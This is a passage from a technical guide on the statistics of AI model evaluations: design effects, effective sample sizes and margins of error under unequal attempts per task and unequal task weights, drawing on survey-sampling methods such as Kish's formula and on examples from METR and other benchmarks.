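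In *Relative efficiency of unequal versus equal cluster sizes* (2007), van Breukelen, Candel and Berger computed the relative efficiency, the variance with equal groups divided by the variance with unequal groups, for a range of size distributions. The loss of efficiency rarely exceeded 10%, and recruiting 11% more groups made up for it. For yes-or-no outcomes, Candel and van Breukelen found in *Sample size adjustments for varying cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* (2010) that 14% more groups were enough in many cases. The loss disappears as ρ approaches 0 or 1. In between, the lowest relative efficiency is 1 − CV²/4 by their approximation.

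These figures come from mixed-effects models, which weight the groups efficiently, so they do not apply to a pooled rate. With minimum-variance weights, Example A loses 8% of its efficiency at ρ = 0.5, and 9% more tasks would make up for the loss. The task-average rate would need 11% more tasks, and the pooled rate 38% more. The approximation also slightly understates the loss when the numbers of attempts are this uneven. It puts the worst loss at 11%, while the exact calculation gives almost 13%, at a ρ of about 0.18. According to Zhan and colleagues, this line of work mainly covered groups averaging 20 to 55 people, but AI evaluations often have only a handful of attempts per task. An evaluator who knows the number of attempts on each task can add up the effective sample sizes directly instead of using the approximation.

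Severe imbalance reduces precision more. In *Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes*, Guittet, Ravaud and Giraudeau (2006) simulated each trial design 5,000 times under several patterns of recruitment. Random scatter in group sizes made almost no difference. They then placed 80% of the patients in 20% of the groups, a CV of 1.5. With ten groups per arm and a ρ of 0.02, the chance of detecting a real effect (power) fell from 80% to 62%, and the false positive rate rose to 9% instead of the intended 5%. The damage was greatest with few groups or a high ρ. They also calculated that, with ten groups per arm and a ρ of 0.005, power fell only to 77% when one group in ten recruited half the patients, but to 54% when it recruited 90%.

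For a given CV, the high ρ of AI evaluations usually makes the pooled rate lose more precision. The pooled rate's variance increases by CV² times m̄ρ/(1 − ρ + m̄ρ). That fraction is 0.56 in the simulated design, which has a ρ of 0.02 and about 63 patients per group. With five attempts per task and a ρ of 0.5, it is 0.83, so the increase is most of the maximum, CV².

Comparisons within the same groups lose less precision. Kristunas and colleagues simulated stepped-wedge trials, in which every group starts without the treatment and switches to it at a random time, so that each group serves as its own control. Even with a CV near 1.7, power never fell more than 1.7 percentage points below its calculated value. The loss should also be small when an evaluator compares two models on the same tasks with the same schedule of attempts, because differences in difficulty that affect both models equally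 cancel out, leaving smaller differences between tasks.

Groups that recruit nobody can reduce precision more than groups that recruit unevenly. Kerry and Bland found that, with minimum-variance weights, variation in practice size reduced precision only slightly as long as no practice dropped out. When the expected number of participants per practice was low, most of the loss came from practices that recruited no patients. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent is a task with no scored attempts. If two of ten tasks have none and the other eight share the 60 attempts equally, the effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 is 14.1 instead of 17.1, and more attempts on those eight tasks cannot raise it above 16.

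## How much precision do unequal task weights cost?

Example B has ten attempts on every task, so it loses no precision to uneven attempts, but four of its twenty tasks carry 60% of the weight. Kish, who supplied the design effect for repeated interviews, also worked out how much unequal weights reduce precision. The calculation uses only the weights, so an evaluator can do it before the first run.

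### Kish's formula

Suppose that every task has m attempts and that a single attempt has the same variance, σ², on every task. The observed success rate on each task then has variance σ²/m, and the fixed-suite formula for the variance of the weighted success rate becomes

(σ²/m) Σ W_i²

With equal weights, every W_i is 1/T. The sum then has T terms of 1/T², which makes 1/T, and the variance is σ²/(mT). Dividing the weighted variance by this one gives the design effect of the weights:

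T Σ W_i²

Evaluators usually start from raw weights w_i, such as the 6s and 1s in Example B, and divide each by their total to get W_i. In terms of raw weights, the design effect is T Σw_i²/(Σw_i)², which is the mean of the squared weights divided by the square of their mean. Since the mean of the squares equals the squared mean plus the variance, this ratio is

1 + CV²

where CV is now the coefficient of variation of the task weights. The same expression set the upper limit on the loss from pooling unequal attempts, because pooling weights each task by its number of attempts.

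In Example B, the raw weights have a mean of 2, and their squares have a mean of (4 × 36 + 16 × 1)/20 = 8. The design effect is 8/2² = 2. Calculating it from the shares gives the same answer, 20 × (4 × 0.15² + 16 × 0.025²) = 2. The variance is twice what it would be with equal weights, and the margin of error is 41% wider.

The effective number of tasks is the number of tasks divided by the design effect, T/(1 + CV²), which simplifies to 1/ΣW_i². In Example B, the effective number for twenty tasks is ten. If the tasks represent a larger population, the choice of tasks adds variance of σ_b² Σ W_i², which is also the same as with ten equally weighted tasks.

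One heavily weighted task is enough to keep the effective number of tasks low. ΣW_i² is at least the square of the largest weight, so the effective number cannot exceed one divided by that square. If a single task holds half the weight, the suite is equivalent to at most four equally weighted tasks, however many others it contains.

### Unequal variance in pass/fail tasks

Kish derived his formula in 1965 for weights that vary haphazardly, for instance because a survey corrects for people who did not answer (Park and Lee, 2004, *Design Effects for the Weighted Mean and Total Estimators*). He assumed a random sample divided into classes, with one weight per class and the same variance in every class. Under those conditions, unequal weights can only reduce precision. Zipf and Valliant (2026), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, call the assumptions "extremely restrictive" and say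 the formula is popular because it is easy to compute.

Equal variance is a demanding condition for pass/fail tasks because the variance of an attempt, p_i(1 − p_i), depends on the success rate. It is 0.25 for a task that the model passes half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and zero if the model always passes or always fails. Success rates between 30% and 70% are close enough, since the variance there is at least 0.21, but many tasks fall outside that range. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gives an example on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

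Suppose the model in Example B never solves the four heavy tasks and solves each of the sixteen light ones half the time. Its threat-weighted rate is 20%. An evaluator using Kish's formula would double the variance of 200 independent attempts at that rate. That variance is 0.2 × 0.8/200, so the standard error would be 4.0 percentage points. The fixed-suite formula, Σ W_i² p_i(1 − p_i)/m_i, uses each task's own variance. The heavy tasks have zero variance and the light ones contribute 16 × 0.025² × 0.25/10, so the standard error is 1.6 points.

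The table repeats the calculation for other success rates. Its last column is the variance of the weighted rate divided by the variance of the task-average rate, which measures the true effect of the weights on variance for this fixed suite. Kish's formula gives a ratio of 2 in every row.

| Success rate on heavy tasks | Success rate on light tasks | Weighted rate | Standard error, Kish | Standard error, fixed suite | True cost of weighting |
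|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 60% | 36% | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0% | 30% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 9 |

Unequal weights multiply the variance by a factor whose actual value is the average of (TW_i)² over the tasks, counting each task in proportion to its variance. In Example B, a heavy task has three times the weight it would have under equal weighting, so its (TW_i)² is 9, and a light task has half, so its (TW_i)² is 0.25. If all the randomness is in the heavy tasks, the variance rises ninefold, and if it is all in the light tasks, the variance falls to a quarter. Kish's figure of 2 is correct if the task variances are equal, or more generally if the squared weights are uncorrelated with them.

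Threat weights tend to produce cases like those in the first two rows, because the tasks that matter most to a threat are often the hardest, and results vary little on tasks a model rarely passes. In these cases, Kish's formula makes the margin of error too wide. The figure of 1.6 points in the first row assumes that the heavily weighted tasks have a success rate of exactly zero, which forty failures cannot establish.

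An evaluator who has the counts for each task therefore doesn't need Kish's formula for a fixed suite. The formula is most useful during planning, when the success rates are unknown and equal variance is a reasonable guess.

### Weights related to the outcome

Kish's second condition is that the weights vary for reasons other than precision. Survey designers often break this condition deliberately. A survey of hospital spending might sample large hospitals more often than small ones, because spending differs most among large hospitals. Each hospital's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so the weights are very unequal, but the inequality comes from an efficient design. In the documentation for *deffK*, a widely used software function for Kish's formula, Valliant, Dever and Kreuter warn against applying it where unequal weighting is more efficient than equal weighting.

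Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, derived a correction. It starts from a straight line fitted through the population, with the chance of selection on one axis and the outcome on the other. If r is the correlation between the two, a is the line's intercept and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the design effect is approximately

(1 − r²)(1 + CV²) + (a/σ)² CV²

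The first term is Kish's figure, reduced by the share of the outcome's variance that the chance of selection explains. The second term arises because Spencer was estimating a population total, such as all hospitals' combined spending. Spencer noted that when the outcome and the chance of selection are uncorrelated, the result is close to Kish's if a/σ is near zero.

A success rate is a mean, and the formula for a mean is different, as Park and Lee noted in a 2002 newsletter of the IASS, an international association of survey statisticians. The second term becomes CV² times (r/CV_p)², where CV_p is the coefficient of variation of the chances of selection. With no correlation, this term is zero and Kish's 1 + CV² remains. Park and Lee conclude that a design effect depends on the outcome being measured as well as on the design, so an evaluator cannot assume that a figure from one outcome applies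 to another.

The correction can be large. Zipf and Valliant drew a sample of 50 mental health organisations to estimate total spending, with each organisation's chance of selection proportional to its number of beds. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.26, which would make the sample only as precise as a simple random sample of eight. Spencer's formula gave 0.71, which makes it as precise as a simple random sample of about 70. A third formula, which also uses other facts about each organisation, gave 0.65.

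That third formula, from *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* (Henry and Valliant, 2015), covers surveys that adjust their weights to match known population totals. To test it, Henry and Valliant built an artificial population of 50,000 tax returns from non-profit organisations, drew 10,000 samples at each of three sizes and measured the actual design effects. Kish's formula overstated them by 102% to 159%. Spencer's full formula was within 10%, but the simplified version given above overstated them by 70% to 98% because it ignores any link between the weights and the scatter around the fitted line. In an AI evaluation, the corresponding mistake is to assume that heavily weighted tasks are as variable as lightly weighted ones.

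Henry and Valliant also simulated a yes/no outcome, whether a person received Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Kish's formula gave a value only 6% to 7% too high for this outcome. This is weak evidence that the formula is accurate for pass/fail tasks, because the weights in that simulation hardly varied and Kish's design effect was close to 1.

None of these formulas applies directly to threat weights, which express importance and do not correct for unequal chances of selection. For a fixed suite, calculating directly from per-task rates is simpler and more accurate. The survey results mainly show how large the error can be when an evaluator looks only at the weights.

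Kish's formula also measures only variance. Little and Vartivarian point out in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that it ignores the reduction in bias that is the main purpose of weighting for nonresponse. Weighting tasks can reduce bias too. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of the heavily weighted tasks and 60% of the lightly weighted ones. If the threat-weighted rate is the right target, the weights remove a bias of 16 points and raise the standard error only from 3.3 points to 4.1.

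### METR's family weights

METR weights its tasks to correct for repetition in the suite. In a 2026 note on its method, METR puts the suite at about 230 tasks in about 80 families, which are groups of one to 20 similar tasks. Each task in a family of s tasks gets a raw weight of 1/√s. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which its fitted curve gives a model a 50% chance of success, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR fits the curve to each task's observed success rate, so the number of attempts does not change a task's weight.

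METR's rule gives each task in a family of s tasks a weight of 1/√s, so the family's total weight is s × 1/√s = √s. A family of sixteen therefore counts as much as four single tasks. It would count as sixteen if all tasks had equal weight and as one if all families did, so the rule is a compromise.

The family sizes limit how large 1 + CV² can be for the suite. Each family's squared weights add up to s × 1/s = 1, so the sum of squares for the whole suite equals the number of families, about 80. With 230 tasks in 80 families of one to 20 tasks each, 1 + CV² cannot exceed about 1.6, even if every family has either one task or 20, so the effective number of tasks is at least about 144. These figures are only a guide, because METR fits a curve to the results rather than averaging them.

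Even an increase in variance by a factor below 1.6 may not be a real loss of precision, because Kish's formula treats the tasks as independent, and tasks in one family resemble each other. In a suite of ten single tasks and one family of sixteen, METR's rule gives each single task a weight of 1 and each family task a weight of 1/4. The weights add up to 14 and their squares to 11, so 1 + CV² is 26 × 11/14² = 1.46. By Kish's formula, the 26 tasks are therefore equivalent to 17.8 equally weighted ones.

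Now let κ be the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same family. The family contains 16 × 15 = 240 ordered pairs of tasks, and each pair adds κ times the product of its two weights. As a multiple of the variance of one task's result, the variance of the average is

(26 + 240κ)/26² with equal task weights

(11 + 15κ)/14² with METR's weights

The two variances are equal when κ is about 0.06. Above that, METR's weights give the more precise estimate, although Kish's formula still gives a 46% increase in variance for them. The next table converts the variances into the number of unrelated, equally weighted tasks that would give the same precision.

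| Correlation within the family (κ) | Equal task weights | METR's weights | Equal family weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| 0.1 | 13.5 | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| 0.2 | 9.1 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 |

With equal task weights, the family of sixteen dominates the average, so precision falls quickly as its tasks become more alike. Equal family weights are the safest choice if the tasks are near-copies. METR's weights give the most precise estimate when κ equals 1/(√s + 1), where s is the number of tasks in the family. This is 0.2 for a family of sixteen and 0.33 for a family of four.

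METR describes these tasks as somewhat similar, so their correlation is probably above 0.06. In Qiu's mathematics problems, the predicted growth in the standard deviation implies a correlation of about 0.76 between variants of one template. Tasks within METR's families are less alike than those variants, but κ would have to be very small for equal task weights to give a more precise estimate in a suite like this one.

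METR computes its margins of error with a hierarchical bootstrap, which needs no estimate of κ. García-Carrasco and colleagues resampled whole tasks, whereas METR resamples families, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task, and recalculates the weights and the curve each time. Because whole families enter or leave the sample together, the interval accounts for the similarity between tasks in the same family. If anything, this procedure makes intervals slightly too wide, since the differences between families already include chance variation from individual tasks and attempts, and resampling those tasks and attempts adds some of that variation again.

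For recent models these intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, while removing the family weights changes METR's results by less than 10%. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR left out its public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about twelve hours to just over seven. Most other models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 came from a few machine learning research tasks on which it did unusually well. Leaving out a task amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so including those few tasks affected this model's result more than the family weights did.

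### Weights for difficulty, money and use

Some suites apply unequal weights only within tasks. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on twelve tasks in running computer infrastructure, such as recovering a crashed server. It averaged three attempts on each task and then averaged the tasks equally, so 1 + CV² is 1 and the effective number of tasks is still twelve. Within most tasks, the score is the share of checks passed, weighted by difficulty.

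Such weights can still change the score. Across the suite, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it lasted and 38.9% of those on whether the agent cleaned up afterwards. Weighting the three categories equally would produce a score of 70%. Giving 80% of the weight to whether the repair worked and 10% to each of the others would produce 85%. Gao and colleagues derived their check weights from the evaluation campaign and then froze them, so all 18 configurations share the same weights. However, the weights come from the same campaign they are used to score.

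Weighting tasks by price produces more extreme weights, because prices can differ by orders of magnitude. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of freelance programming jobs, weights each job by its payout. Suppose 99 jobs pay $250 each and one pays $25,000. The large job has just over half the weight, 1 + CV² is 25.5, and the hundred jobs give about as much precision as four equally weighted ones. If the model always fails the large job, its score will be very stable from run to run, but a claim about similar jobs elsewhere would still rest largely on one example. A dollar total is a reasonable measure of how much of this particular work a model could have done, but it is a poor measure of general programming ability.

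Weights based on use can be just as concentrated. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, one of two tasks makes up three quarters of the work, so the effective number of tasks is 1/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6.

### The choice of threat weights

An evaluator can count repetition, payouts and frequency of use, but has to judge how relevant a task is to a threat. They might ask experts how much each task would help an attacker, or work through the steps of an attack and give more weight to the tasks that test its hardest steps. Either way, someone has to turn a judgement such as "high relevance" into a number.

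That conversion alone can determine the precision. Suppose experts rate ten of twenty tasks as low in relevance, six as medium and four as high. The effective number of tasks is 16.5 with weights of 1, 2 and 3, but 5.4 with weights of 1, 10 and 100. Both scales preserve the experts' ranking. The second would suit a threat in which each step up in relevance means ten times the expected harm, but ratings of low, medium and high don't show how much the expected harm differs between steps.

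When experts disagree about task weights, averaging their weights can make the score more precise. Suppose two experts each give a weight of 6 to four of 20 tasks and 1 to the rest, but choose entirely different sets of four. The averaged weights are 3.5 on eight tasks and 1 on the other twelve, which raises the effective number of tasks from 10 to 14.5. The margin of error shrinks only because the experts disagree, and that disagreement makes the meaning of the score less certain.

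The score itself moves with the weights according to the formula that earlier gave the gap between the pooled and task-average rates:

threat-weighted rate − task-average rate = r × CV × SD

Here r is the correlation across tasks between weight and success rate. The CV is the same as in Kish's formula, so weights that reduce precision more can also change the score more. If success rates differ little between tasks, no choice of weights changes the score much.

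In Example B, the success rate is 20% on heavy tasks and 60% on light ones, the SD of success rates across tasks is 16 points, and r is −1. The table shows the effect of changing the weight of a heavy task relative to a light one, with standard errors for a fixed suite.

| Weight of a heavy task | Share of weight on the four heavy tasks | Effective number of tasks | Score | Standard error (points) |
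|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 52% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 33% | 18 | 47% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 43% | 15.1 | 43% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 60% | 10 | 36% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 71% | 7.5 | 31% | 4.7 |
| Light tasks ignored | 100% | 4 | 20% | 6.3 |

An expert who considers the four tasks "several times" as relevant as the others could defend any weight from 3 to 10, and the score would range from 43% to 31%. The margin of error does not account for this range, because the variance formula treats the weights as known. More attempts would narrow the margin of error but not this range. An evaluator can report the score at both ends of the range, or report separate rates for the heavy tasks (20%) and the light tasks (60%) so that readers can apply their own weights.

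Heavy weights also magnify the effect of faults in individual tasks. If a broken grading program rejected every correct solution to one light task, the score in Example B would fall by at most 2.5 points. The same fault in a heavy task could lower the score by as much as 15 points, more than three standard errors, and make a dangerous model look much safer. An evaluator with limited time to check the grading programs should start with the heaviest tasks.

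## How do the two design effects combine?

Example A has unequal attempts and Example B has unequal task weights, but an evaluation can easily have both. If runs crash in a suite with threat weights, the tasks left with fewer attempts may account for much of the score. Multiplying the design effect for the weights by the one for repeated attempts works if every task has the same number of attempts. Otherwise the product can be far too high or far too low, and the exact formula takes hardly more work.

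### Kish's product formula

Kish proposed the multiplication in 1987, in the question-and-answer column of the International Association of Survey Statisticians' *Survey Statistician No.17*. A reader had asked how to apply the design effect for clustering to samples with very unequal weights. In terms of attempts and tasks, Kish's answer was

(1 + CV²) × [1 + (m̄ − 1)ρ]

Here CV is the coefficient of variation of the attempt weights, and m̄ is the mean number of attempts per task. Each attempt on task i has weight W_i/m_i, so attempt weights can vary even when all task weights are equal. For the task-average rate in Example A, 1 + CV² is 1.8.

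Kish did not prove that the two factors multiply, and warned that the treatment might be "incomplete and imperfect".

Twelve years later, Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri derived a very similar formula from an explicit model in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (1999). Their model makes the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for the pooled rate. Every observation has variance σ², and only observations from the same cluster are correlated, with covariance ρσ².

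Their derivation takes only a few steps when the clusters are tasks. The weighted rate is the sum of all attempts, each multiplied by W_i/m_i. Task i has m_i attempts, and their variances contribute m_i × (W_i/m_i)² × σ², or σ²W_i²/m_i. The task also has m_i(m_i − 1) ordered pairs of attempts. Each pair contributes (W_i/m_i)² × ρσ², and together they contribute ρσ²(W_i² − W_i²/m_i). Adding up both contributions over all tasks gives the variance of the weighted rate:

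σ²[(1 − ρ)Σ(W_i²/m_i) + ρΣW_i²]

The same number of independent, equally weighted attempts would give σ²/n. Dividing by this and rearranging produces a design effect in Kish's form:

n·Σ(W_i²/m_i) × [1 + (b* − 1)ρ], where b* = ΣW_i² / Σ(W_i²/m_i)

The factor n·Σ(W_i²/m_i) equals 1 + CV² for the attempt weights, as in Kish's formula. The only difference is that b* replaces the mean number of attempts. Like that mean, b* is an average of the m_i, but it weights task i in proportion to W_i²/m_i. It is the size-biased mean for the pooled rate and the harmonic mean for the task-average rate, so both of the earlier design effects for unequal attempts are special cases of this formula.

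### Within-task and between-task variance

The variance formula is easier to interpret than the product. As in the equal-attempts case, extra attempts shrink only the within-task term, (1 − ρ)Σ(W_i²/m_i). Only more tasks or more even weights shrink the between-task term, ρΣW_i².

The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of these two terms. Since ΣW_i² is 1 divided by the effective number of tasks, the effective sample size cannot exceed the effective number of tasks divided by ρ, however many attempts the evaluator makes.

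Evaluations can get very close to that limit. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and ran each task 100 times. That distribution implies a ρ of 1/3, so the between-task term should make up 98% of the variance. Treating the 2,000 runs as independent would make the standard error almost six times too small. The code evaluation by Zhou and colleagues had only five runs per problem, but at their median ρ of 0.744 the between-task term was still 94% of the total. Even unlimited further runs on the same problems would have cut the standard error by only about 3%.

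If a claim covers only the tasks in the suite, the variance consists only of the within-task term. Some evaluations report only this term. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether AI research agents can improve themselves, divides the variance of the scores on each task by that task's number of valid runs, then combines the results with equal task weights. A single run gives no variance estimate, so a task with only one valid run gets the average variance of the same agent's other tasks in that field. One agent scored 0.5053 before a round of self-improvement and 0.5090 after it, with standard errors of 0.0058 and 0.0035. The gain is smaller than its own standard error even for these tasks, and a claim about other research tasks would need a wider margin of error.

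Orlanski and colleagues use two kinds of standard error. For their main scores and the differences between them, they use a rerun standard error, which covers only the randomness of repeated runs. They report standard errors clustered by task for pass rates and costs.

### Equal attempts and unequal weights

When every task has m attempts, b* is simply m and n·Σ(W_i²/m_i) becomes TΣW_i², which is 1 + CV² for the task weights. The design effect is then

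(1 + CV²)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Under the model, the combined design effect is exactly the product of the two design effects. In Example B, the weights have a design effect of 2. With ρ = 0.3, ten attempts per task have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The product is 7.4, so the 200 attempts have an effective sample size of 27.0.

An evaluator who wants to reuse ρ from a weighted evaluation has to separate the two factors. Kish saw published design effects that researchers had attributed entirely to clustering, although much of the increase probably came from the weights. In Example B, that mistake would mean solving 1 + 9ρ = 7.4, which gives a ρ of 0.71. Dividing 7.4 by the weighting factor of 2 first gives the correct ρ of 0.3.

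The product is exact here because a threat weight applies to a whole task. Survey weights, by contrast, often vary within a cluster, for example when interviewers select one person from each household and people in large households need higher weights. Suppose Example B had the same attempt weights but spread them evenly, so that every task had two heavy attempts and eight light ones. Then b* would be 5 instead of 10, and the design effect would be 4.4 instead of 7.4.

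Survey statisticians have been cautious about multiplying the two design effects. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, would do so only when the weights are random or nearly so, and see "little theoretical justification" for it beyond the model by Gabler and colleagues. In their own example, a planned survey of 5,000 households with 17 in each sampled area, they multiply 1.22 for unequal weights by 1.80 for clustering to get 2.20. The weights are not random, since they depend on the province. But the product is still exact, because every household in an area has the same weight and every area supplies the same number of households.

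Part of the caution applies to AI evaluations, because the model assumes that weights are unrelated to success rates, but threat weights are often related to them.

### Lost attempts on heavy tasks

Suppose that each of the four heavy tasks in Example B has only four attempts instead of ten, for reasons unrelated to the results. The evaluation loses 24 attempts, or 12% of the total. The between-task term stays at 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The within-task term rises from 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 to 0.7 × 0.0235 = 0.0165, and the effective sample size falls by 20%, from 27.0 to 21.5. If the model's overall success rate is near 50%, the standard error rises from 9.6 to 10.8 percentage points.

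Losing the same number of attempts from light tasks would have little effect. The table compares this with other changes to Example B, all at ρ = 0.3. Both terms are multiples of σ².

| Version of Example B | Attempts | Within-task term | Between-task term | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 200 | 0.0070 | 0.0300 | 27.0 |
| Each heavy task keeps 4 attempts | 176 | 0.0165 | 0.0300 | 21.5 |
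| Eight light tasks keep 7 attempts each | 176 | 0.0072 | 0.0300 | 26.9 |
| 20 attempts on every task | 400 | 0.0035 | 0.0300 | 29.9 |
| Twice as many tasks of each kind | 400 | 0.0035 | 0.0150 | 54.1 |
| Heavy tasks weighted 3 instead of 6 | 200 | 0.0046 | 0.0199 | 40.7 |

Running another 200 attempts on the existing tasks raises the effective sample size by about a tenth, while running them on new tasks doubles it. Halving the heavy weight raises the effective sample size by half without any new runs, but it also changes what the score measures.

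The total number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to how much a loss matters. In both the second and third rows of the table, for example, 88% of runs finished.

### The mean number of attempts

The exact formula needs b*, but evaluators often use the mean number of attempts. Kaur defines the design effect for red-team benchmarks with the mean cluster size. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calls the mean a reasonable approximation when cluster sizes are unequal, which is true if they are only slightly unequal. Anglin tested the resulting intervals on simulated texts from groups of people, who averaged either three texts each with a standard deviation of one, or 30 texts each with a standard deviation of five. With Anglin's ρ of about 0.1, using the mean understates the design effect of a pooled rate by only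 2% or 3%, so the simulations provide no evidence about a case like Example A.

The next table shows what happens when the evaluator puts the mean into Kish's formula and the numbers of attempts are very unequal. Example A has a ρ of 0.5, and Example B again has a ρ of 0.3.

| Estimate | Mean attempts | b* | Design effect with the mean | Exact design effect | Effective sample size with the mean | Exact effective sample size |
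|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, task-average rate | 6 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| Example A, pooled rate | 6 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 17.1 | 12.4 |
| Example B, four attempts on each heavy task | 8.8 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 21.5 |

For the task-average rate, using the mean makes 60 attempts across all ten tasks worth only 9.5 independent attempts. This is impossible, because one attempt on each task would already be worth ten. For the pooled rate, the error is in the opposite direction, as the earlier calculation for Example A showed.

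The direction of the error depends on how W_i²/m_i changes with m_i. If it tends to fall as the number of attempts rises, the mean number of attempts is too large, and if it tends to rise, the mean is too small. The mean is exactly right when each task's weight is proportional to the square root of its number of attempts. METR's weights happen to follow the same pattern for tasks within families, since a family of s tasks has a total weight of √s, so an evaluator can use the mean family size to work out the effect of similarity between tasks in the same family.

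A second shortcut takes the weighting factor from the task weights instead of the attempt weights. For Example B with four attempts on each heavy task, that factor is still 2, while the correct one is 4.1. Multiplying 2 by the clustering factor for an average of 8.8 attempts leads to an effective sample size of 26.3, which hides most of the loss.

These errors are relevant to Gabler and colleagues' claim that Kish's formula gives a conservative value for the design effect. They prove that b* cannot exceed another average, b_w, which weights each observation's cluster size by the square of that observation's weight, so using b_w in the formula never understates the design effect. If all clusters are the same size, b_w equals the mean cluster size, and Kish's original formula is conservative too.

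The proof does not cover the mean when cluster sizes differ. b_w also provides no safety margin in an AI evaluation, because attempts on the same task all have the same weight, which makes b_w equal to b*. Using the largest m_i in the formula would be conservative, but for the task-average rate in Example A it gives a design effect of 9.9 when the true value is 3.9. An evaluator who knows the m_i and the weights has no reason to use anything other than b*.

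Survey data show errors in both directions. In Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005), Lynn and Gabler calculated b* for 15 countries in the European Social Survey. It was above the mean cluster size in nine countries and below it in six. Norway had the largest difference because its sample design produced clusters of very different sizes. Its mean was 18.7 and its b* was 44.1. At a ρ of 0.02, Norway's clustering factor would be 1.35 with the mean and 1.86 with b*.

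In the six countries where the mean was too large, weights varied within clusters because interviewers selected one person per address. Lynn and Gabler show that without such variation, the mean is too large only if small clusters tend to have large weights, a pattern they found in no country. But every task-average rate with unequal attempts has this pattern, because an attempt counts for more on a task with fewer attempts. Experience with surveys is therefore a poor guide to the size or direction of the error in AI evaluations.

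### Groups of tasks with different ρ

So far every task has had the same ρ, but heavy and light tasks may differ. Mustahsan and colleagues found their lowest ρ on the hardest questions, for instance. Gabler, Häder and Lynn dealt with a similar problem in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2006), because some countries in the European Social Survey used different sampling methods in different regions. Let group k have n_k attempts, a share V_k of the total weight, and its own design effect, D_k. The overall design effect is

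Σ (n/n_k) V_k² D_k

The overall design effect can exceed the design effect of every group, so it is not an average of them. In Germany, the predicted design effects were 1.39 in the east, 1.35 in the west and 1.51 for the whole country. The national figure was higher because the survey sampled the east at a much higher rate than the west.

In Example B, the heavy tasks have 40 attempts and 60% of the weight, so their design effect is multiplied by 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, compared with only 1.25 × 0.16 = 0.2 for the light tasks. If ρ is 0.5 on the heavy tasks and 0.3 on the light ones, the effective sample size falls from 27.0 to 18.8. If the two values are swapped, it falls only to 25.8. An evaluator who can measure ρ well on only some tasks should choose the heavy ones.

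Valliant, Dever and Kreuter provide a function, *deffCR*, for Chen and Rust's 2017 extension of Kish's formula to samples with several stages and separate strata. They warn users not to add its components across strata unless the strata have the same ρ, cluster size and variation in weights.

### Estimating the variance from task rates

Once results are in, an evaluator doesn't need ρ. Observed success rates vary across tasks because some tasks are harder and because each rate includes chance, so their spread already reflects both terms of the variance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests AI agents on business workflows, relies on this. Its bootstrap resamples whole tasks, as García-Carrasco and colleagues' did, and adds no separate allowance for randomness within tasks.

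The same idea leads to a simple formula. Let P̂ be the weighted success rate. Subtract P̂ from each task's observed rate, square the difference, multiply by W_i² and add up the results:

ΣW_i²(p̂_i − P̂)²

With the weights of the pooled rate, this is the square of Miller's clustered standard error. It is somewhat too small, because each task pulls P̂ towards its own rate, and heavy tasks pull hardest. For equal weights, multiplying by T/(T − 1) corrects the bias exactly. For the weights in Example B, that correction still leaves the variance about 13% too low if all the task rates are equally variable. An exact correction uses c_i = W_i²/(1 − 2W_i) in place of W_i²:

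Σc_i(p̂_i − P̂)² / (1 + Σc_i)

This works for any numbers of attempts and any weights below one half, provided that tasks are independent and neither the weights nor the numbers of attempts are related to difficulty.

In Example A, every task's rate is 25 points from the task average, and the formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points. The earlier calculation, which assumed a ρ of 0.5, gave 11.0 points; a ρ of about 0.1 would have given 8.3. The direct estimate uses the evaluation's own data instead of an assumed ρ, but with only ten tasks it is uncertain by roughly a quarter of its value.

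The usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval does not account for this uncertainty. Anglin uses a larger multiplier from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, this raised the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value from 93.0% to 94.7%. For Example A, with nine degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.26 and the interval runs from about 6% to 44%.

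Unequal weights reduce the degrees of freedom further. Orlanski and colleagues use the Welch–Satterthwaite approximation, which accounts for some tasks contributing more to the variance than others. They still do not guarantee 95% coverage, because they have only three runs per task. Applying the same approximation to the task rates in Example B gives about five degrees of freedom instead of 19, since the four heavy tasks account for 90% of ΣW_i², so the multiplier rises from 2.09 to 2.57.

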